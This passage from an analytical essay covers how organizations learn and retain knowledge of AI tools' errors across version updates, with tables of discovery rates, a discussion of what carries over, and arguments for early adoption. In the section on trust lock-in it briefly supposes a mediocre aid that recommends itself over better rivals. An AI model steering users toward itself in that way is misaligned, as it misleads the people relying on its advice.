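For a life of 12 weeks, this is about 62% at the higher rate and 21% at the lower one. At the lower rate, there is also a 62% chance that the next version will arrive before anyone has reported the failure at all. Other release schedules give:

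| Time between versions | 1 discovery a week (every failure recognized and reported) | 0.2 a week | 0.04 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 weeks | 80% | 37% | 9% |
| 12 weeks | 92% | 62% | 21% |
| 26 weeks | 96% | 81% | 38% |
| 52 weeks | 98% | 90% | 58% |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that the first report immediately protects everyone. If the organization needs three weeks to work out the pattern and tell its staff, the 62% falls to 40%.

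Testing each version before releasing it to staff can make up for slow reporting. If testing finds half of all new failures, the organization with the lower discovery rate will know about a failure for 60% of the version's life on average, instead of 21%. That is almost as good as getting analysts to report five times as many errors.

Reviewers can save effort on such a test by concentrating on the outputs that changed. If the 100 cases in the earlier example had yes-or-no answers, the update would change only 15 answers, correcting ten errors and introducing five. A reviewer who examined those 15 would find every new error. Written analyses are harder to compare because the wording can change when the meaning doesn't.

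Keeping the old model as a backup helps less. Sheng and Lu sent the 10% of cases that looked riskiest back to the old model. In the three examples they report in detail, accuracy changed by −0.3, 0 and +1.8 percentage points. The old model corrected some of the new errors but brought back some of its own.

### What carries over to the next version?

An organization that has used a tool for a year has more than a list of errors, and some of what it has depends very little on the version:

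| What the organization has | Why it may carry over | What could make it useless |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels | They work the same way for every version | Staff stop getting useful replies |
| Habits of checking | Staff still check against the same evidence | The new version fails at something they never checked |
| Test cases with known answers | Every version can take the same test | A newer model learned the answers in training |
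| Knowledge of what the tool isn't told | Many updates leave the tool's inputs alone | The supplier connects it to new data |
| Knowledge of which questions are hard | Some questions are hard for most models | The new version fails on easy ones |
| Specific error patterns | The new version may have the same flaw | The update removes the flaw or adds others |

A failure caused by missing information is likely to survive more updates than one caused by a quirk of the model. McKinley's co-authors advise planners to override a forecast only when they know about something the system doesn't, such as a supplier's strike. This advice will still apply to strikes after each update, until the system starts receiving news about them.

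Sheng and Lu's results help show whether users' knowledge of hard questions still applies after an update. They compared correct answers that became wrong after an update with those that stayed correct, and measured how often the old model had been less confident about the one that became wrong. This would happen half the time if confidence were unrelated to which answers became wrong. It happened 65% to 84% of the time on multiple-choice tests, but only 54% to 70% in mathematics and 44% to 70% in programming. On some tasks, answers the old model was less confident about are therefore more likely to become wrong, but a user who checked only those answers would miss many new errors. A model's confidence is also only a rough substitute for what experienced users know about difficult questions.

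Specific error patterns are worth keeping if the organization retests them after each update. When a log entry includes the document that caused the error, someone can run it through the new version and either confirm the warning or delete it. If a failure persists through four 12-week versions and the discovery rate is only 0.04 a week, the organization will still know about the failure for 56% of those 48 weeks on average, as long as it keeps the log after each update. Deleting obsolete warnings also matters, because people soon stop watching for problems that never occur.

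A test set of reports with tables whose units change can stay useful for years if it remains private. Past forecasting questions go out of date much sooner, because each new model's training data may include more of the answers.

The evidence is weakest for habits of checking. In the life-support experiments, students who had practiced catching missed alarms were no better at checking diagnoses, so a habit may help only if the next version fails in a similar way. It is hard to tell from the assembly-line experiment whether people learn a second pattern of errors faster than the first, because the second pattern was usually more complex.

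### The argument for starting early

If some lessons carry over, institutions may have a reason to start using AI reasoning aids before the aids are very good. Forethought argues for getting early versions into use where adoption is likely to be the main obstacle. In steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. As AI does more of the work of research and development, anyone with enough computing power will be able to build strong reasoning aids quickly.
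2. The main obstacle will then be whether people use the right aids and trust them for good reasons.
3. Trust and experience take time, and more computing power can't speed them up much.
4. Using early versions gives people familiarity and feedback that will still be useful with later versions.
5. Institutions should therefore start now, even with mediocre aids.

Starting early may also help with controversial questions, because opponents may be able to agree on how to test an aid and how much weight to give it before anyone knows which side its answers will favor. Once the answers are known, people who dislike them have a reason to reject the method.

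Learning a tool's failure modes takes time, although replay and deliberate searches for failures can replace some of the waiting. What an organization learns about a particular version's errors may last only until the next release, but its routines are more likely to remain useful. The National Hurricane Center already had rules for scoring forecasts when AI weather models appeared, and it needed only one season of scores before it added DeepMind's model to some of its consensus models. An organization without such rules would have had to develop them first.

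This is one favorable example, and weather forecasts are unusually easy to score. A direct test would be to give some teams an aid a year before others, then give everyone the same new version and count how many of its errors each team caught in the first month. If the early teams caught no more than the others, their year of experience would have been of little use for catching the new version's errors.

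Early use also carries the risk of what Forethought calls trust lock-in, where a mediocre aid could become so widely trusted that better ones can't replace it, especially if it recommends itself over its rivals. Forethought replies that some aid will be first in any case, so it isn't clear that developing aids earlier makes a bad outcome more likely. It adds that if the people most worried about lock-in stay out, they will leave the advantage of being first to others. This reply is more useful to developers than to customers, who can lower their own risk by keeping their test cases and error logs independent of any supplier.

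### Will better tools need less learning?

If strong aids will soon be quick to build, an institution could also skip the weak ones and wait for versions with fewer failures to learn about. Suppose a later version of the analysts' aid fails once in 5,000 uses instead of once in 500, and analysts recognize and report the same share of failures as in the better case above:

| | Fails once in 500 uses | Fails once in 5,000 uses |
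|---|---|---|
| Failures in 12 weeks | 12 | 1.2 |
| Share of the version's life during which the failure is known | 62% | 11% |
| Failures that occur before the organization knows about them | 4.5 | 1.1 |

With the better aid, the organization knows less about how the tool fails but encounters far fewer surprises. For an institution that would use both versions for the same work, having fewer surprises is a good reason to wait for the better version.

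However, people are likely to give a better tool more important work. If each failure became more than about four times as damaging, the unexpected failures would do more total damage despite being rarer. Users also tend to check reliable tools less, so they would recognize a smaller share of the failures. And if Stringham and colleagues' comparison of GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o is typical, the remaining errors will be harder to describe.

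The reply is therefore a stronger argument against spending a lot of time on the current version's quirks than against setting up a reporting channel and a private set of test cases. An institution can start both with low-stakes work and use them again when a better tool arrives.
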